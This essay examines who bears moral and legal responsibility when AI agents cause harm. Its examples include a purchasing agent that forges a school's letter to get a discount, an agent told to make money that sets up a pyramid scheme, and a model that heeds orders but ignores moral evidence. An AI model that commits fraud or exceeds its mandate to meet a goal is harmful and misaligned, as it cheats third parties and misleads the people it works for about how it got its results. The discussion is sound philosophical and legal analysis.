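*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) generalises the point, arguing that the ethical risk in AI comes from displacing human responsibility, not from machine autonomy. A being might be responsible without self-determination, so a machine that does not determine its own ends could still be responsible. Even if no machine can be responsible, it does not follow that some person always is, because sometimes nobody may be to blame.

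### A fraud that nobody asked for

Suppose a manager gives an AI agent a budget of £40,000 to buy 50 laptops as cheaply as possible. The usual price is £800 each, but one supplier gives schools 20 per cent off. The agent forges a letter from a school to get the discount and reports a saving of £8,000. The manager didn't ask for fraud, and the developer had trained the model not to commit it.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes a case in which a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money." The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to run it. On a traditional analysis, he says, neither the agent, the user nor the developer is criminally liable, because the agent has no legal personhood or intent and the other two didn't intend the crime. The hired people are liable only if they knew what they were doing.

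A person can be guilty of a crime that an innocent intermediary carries out. Krook cites the case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she gave part of it to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder. But Saunders meant to kill someone, whereas nobody behind the laptop order meant to cheat the supplier.

Popa, who holds that AI systems depend on human goals, would judge the agent by the goals people designed it to serve and by other norms it should not undermine. The agent served its goal of saving money but violated the norm of honesty. Popa would trace this failure to the design, and possibly to the firm that deployed the agent and any institution that certified it. Several explanations can be correct at once, as when an engineer attributes a crash to the state of the road and a police officer attributes it to the driver.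 She thinks responsibility seems to vanish only when we look at the machine's operations and leave out the goals behind them.

This is a sensible way to find out what went wrong, but it doesn't show that the agent is blameless. A human buyer who forged the letter would also have been serving the firm's goal, and we would blame her. Tracing a failure to the design also doesn't show that the designers did anything wrong. Popa herself accepts that people should not be blamed for what they did not fully control.

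### Owning what one does

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, offers a difference between the human buyer and the agent. His argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has the free will that matters for responsibility.
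4. Language models lack both of the features in the second premise.

Keshet concludes that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. Someone who makes a promise understands that she has committed herself, and can later admit that she broke it. Someone who injures another person during an epileptic seizure expresses no commitment, so we don't normally blame her. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs, like a thermometer's, have meaning only for the people who read them. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake.

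Keshet is right that a random draw is not a decision, though a model's variable behaviour might look like choice. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. To simplify, suppose that at the decisive moment the probability of an honest order is 0.9 and that of a forged letter is 0.1. About one run in ten will end in fraud, and only the random draw distinguishes that run from the others.

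But randomness isn't essential to Keshet's case. Software can also be set to take the most probable option every time. With that setting and the probabilities reversed, the agent would always forge the letter, and Keshet would still deny that it had chosen to. So his conclusion depends on the fourth premise, and some of his support for it is out of date. He says that developers train these models to predict human text and use sampling only afterwards, but developers now also train agents on the results of the agents' own sampled runs. "It only learned to predict text" is therefore no longer a good reason to deny that the outputs mean anything to the agent, though the newer training doesn't show that they do.

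His point about consistency is better. A model may write that people should keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. If the purchasing agent had assured the supplier that it never made false claims, that assurance might not have affected its next message.

Keshet says that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions. This doesn't follow from his premises, which show at most that the model is not responsible. The supplier would still need a reason to hold any particular person responsible for the forged letter.

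### Leaving "autonomy" out

In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon would rather keep free will out of the discussion. He is responding to the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who accepts that machines can act on people's behalf but says only humans have "true" autonomy, and with it moral agency, because only they freely choose how to act. Tollon objects that this assumes *libertarianism* about free will, the controversial view that people have free will and that they could not have it if earlier causes determined everything they did. If Strawson's regress argument is sound, people lack the kind of freedom that would separate them from machines.

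Tollon also denies that autonomy implies responsibility. He imagines a military drone that flies to a location a person has programmed and carries out a strike without further guidance. The people there turn out to be civilians. The drone was autonomous in the engineers' sense, but a human made the error, so we would not hold the drone responsible.

He therefore suggests dropping the word from debates about machine moral agency. On this view, the purchasing agent acted for the firm, much as an online trading system does the work of a stockbroker, and calling it autonomous doesn't help us decide who should answer for the fraud. This approach would have quickly defeated Air Canada's argument. It is less helpful with the laptops, because nobody made an error as obvious as sending a drone to the wrong place. Even if we drop the word, we still need to know what kind of control makes someone blameworthy.

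### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed an answer in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, applies to machines. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has *guidance control* over it. The action must come from a decision-making mechanism that meets two conditions:

- *Reasons-responsiveness*: the mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons, including moral ones. It need not respond to every good reason.
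- *Ownership*: the mechanism is the person's own. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) explains this as her taking an attitude towards processes of that kind, so that she sees herself as the agent of the behaviour they produce.

Guidance control is compatible with determinism. It doesn't require that the person could have done otherwise or that she chose her final goals. A human buyer whose parents taught her to value money above everything else could still be responsible for forging the letter if she could respond to reasons against it and saw the decision as hers. So if Fischer and Ravizza are right, responsibility requires more than operational independence but less than self-determination.

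One can test a machine's responsiveness by changing its reasons. For example, one could test whether the agent would have placed an honest order if it had learned that the supplier was close to bankruptcy or that the school would lose its own discount, or only if the manager had forbidden false statements. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 usually obeyed a prohibition but ignored evidence that its target was a real person. An agent that behaved this way would respond to orders much better than to moral reasons, so it would probably fail the first condition.

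Ownership is harder to test, because the agent could write "I take responsibility for the forged letter". Battaglia would not accept this as taking responsibility. She argues that people hold one another responsible within relationships where they demand reasons, resent wrongs, show remorse and recognise each other's right to complain. She thinks machines cannot take part in such relationships, however advanced they become.

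That is plausible for an agent whose apology has no effect after the conversation ends. But neither of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions mentions being human, so guidance control alone doesn't support a claim about every possible machine. Battaglia also needs the claim that no machine could recognise another's moral authority, which she asserts more than she argues for.

She wants people to keep *meaningful human control*, which she stresses takes more than being present. Following Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, she says the people in control must also meet conditions of knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A manager who approves 300 purchases a day with a click has little opportunity to notice a forged letter. By this standard, the manager is a poor candidate for blame, even if her name is on the order, and whoever designed the approval process is a better one.

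### A moral agent without consciousness

Formosa and colleagues also deny that present AI systems are moral agents, but they are more open to the possibility that future ones could be. They use the philosopher James Moor's four levels of ethical agent and illustrate the first three with toasters. One toaster can burn your hand, so it has an ethical impact. Another has a warning light because its designers wanted to prevent burns. A third, imaginary toaster switches on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. Moor's highest level adds consciousness, intentionality and free will.

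A toaster's abilities are too limited for it to count as a moral agent, even at the third level. But Formosa and colleagues think a machine without consciousness might have limited moral agency if it could identify and weigh moral considerations in a wide range of new situations. Engineers might build such a machine by combining ethical rules with learning from examples. Formosa and colleagues acknowledge that it might only appear to deliberate, and that many philosophers think real moral deliberation requires consciousness.

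The purchasing agent that forged the letter would not qualify, so people would have to answer for it. If a later version could weigh the saving against the supplier's loss and forged the letter anyway, it might deserve some blame, because Formosa and colleagues say that moral agents who violate a duty deserve blame unless they have an excuse. They also suggest that a being without consciousness could not be a *moral patient*, one to whom we have duties. Blaming such a being could not hurt it or make it feel remorse. We could record that it was at fault and correct it, but we usually mean much more than that by blaming someone.

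Blaming the agent would not release the firm from liability. If a human employee had forged the letter, she would be guilty of fraud, and the supplier could still have a claim against her employer. So Air Canada's argument would have been bad even if its chatbot had been a moral agent.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that no one is responsible for some of the harms caused by learning machines. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator is held responsible for what a machine does. But Matthias argued that they cannot fairly be held responsible for the behaviour of a machine that learns, because they cannot in principle predict it. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept this *responsibility gap*.

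Matthias is right that it's unfair to blame people for what they could not have foreseen. However, a firm can foresee a kind of harm without being able to predict each instance. Suppose an agent makes a fraudulent claim in one purchase out of 1,000, and the firm uses it for 5,000 purchases a year. Nobody can predict which purchases will involve fraud, but the firm should expect about five a year. If the purchases are independent, the probability of at least one fraud in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or more than 99 per cent.

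When a risk is foreseeable, we can assign duties in advance. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers before anyone gets into difficulty, and we can later ask whether she was watching. Similarly, a developer could have a duty to test its agents for fraud and tell customers the results. A firm that deploys an agent could have a duty to limit what the agent may claim, check a sample of its orders and compensate anyone it cheats. None of this requires the agent to be a moral agent, or anyone to have intended the fraud. If the firm never checked an order, it is to blame for not checking, even though it didn't commit the fraud itself.

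Krook would go further and make users strictly liable for commonly known risks, so a court could convict them without proof that they intended the crime. Strict liability is easier to defend when it leads to compensation rather than a conviction. It seems fair for a firm that keeps the savings from its agent to bear the losses too, but convicting a manager who took every reasonable precaution would punish her for something that was not her fault.

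California has taken a more modest step. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A firm can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the fraud, which is essentially Matthias's argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the plaintiff still has to prove every element of the case.

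The division of duties between developers and their customers remains unsettled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. It also quotes a developer that warned investors it may face claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

Even a good system of duties will leave some wrongs for which nobody deserves blame. If the developer tested the agent properly and the firm checked its orders carefully, one forged letter might still get through. The supplier would recover its £8,000 but might want someone punished, and nobody would deserve it. Tollon mentions this problem as the *retribution gap*. The gap is a real loss for people who think wrongdoing calls for punishment, but punishing a scapegoat would be worse.

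A more practical difficulty is that some agents may have no owner to assign duties to. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an owner may die while the agent continues to operate, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. If such an agent had bought the laptops, the supplier might have nobody to sue. A bank could refuse to let an agent spend money unless an identifiable person or company had agreed to answer for it, but the bank would have to do this before the agent placed the order.
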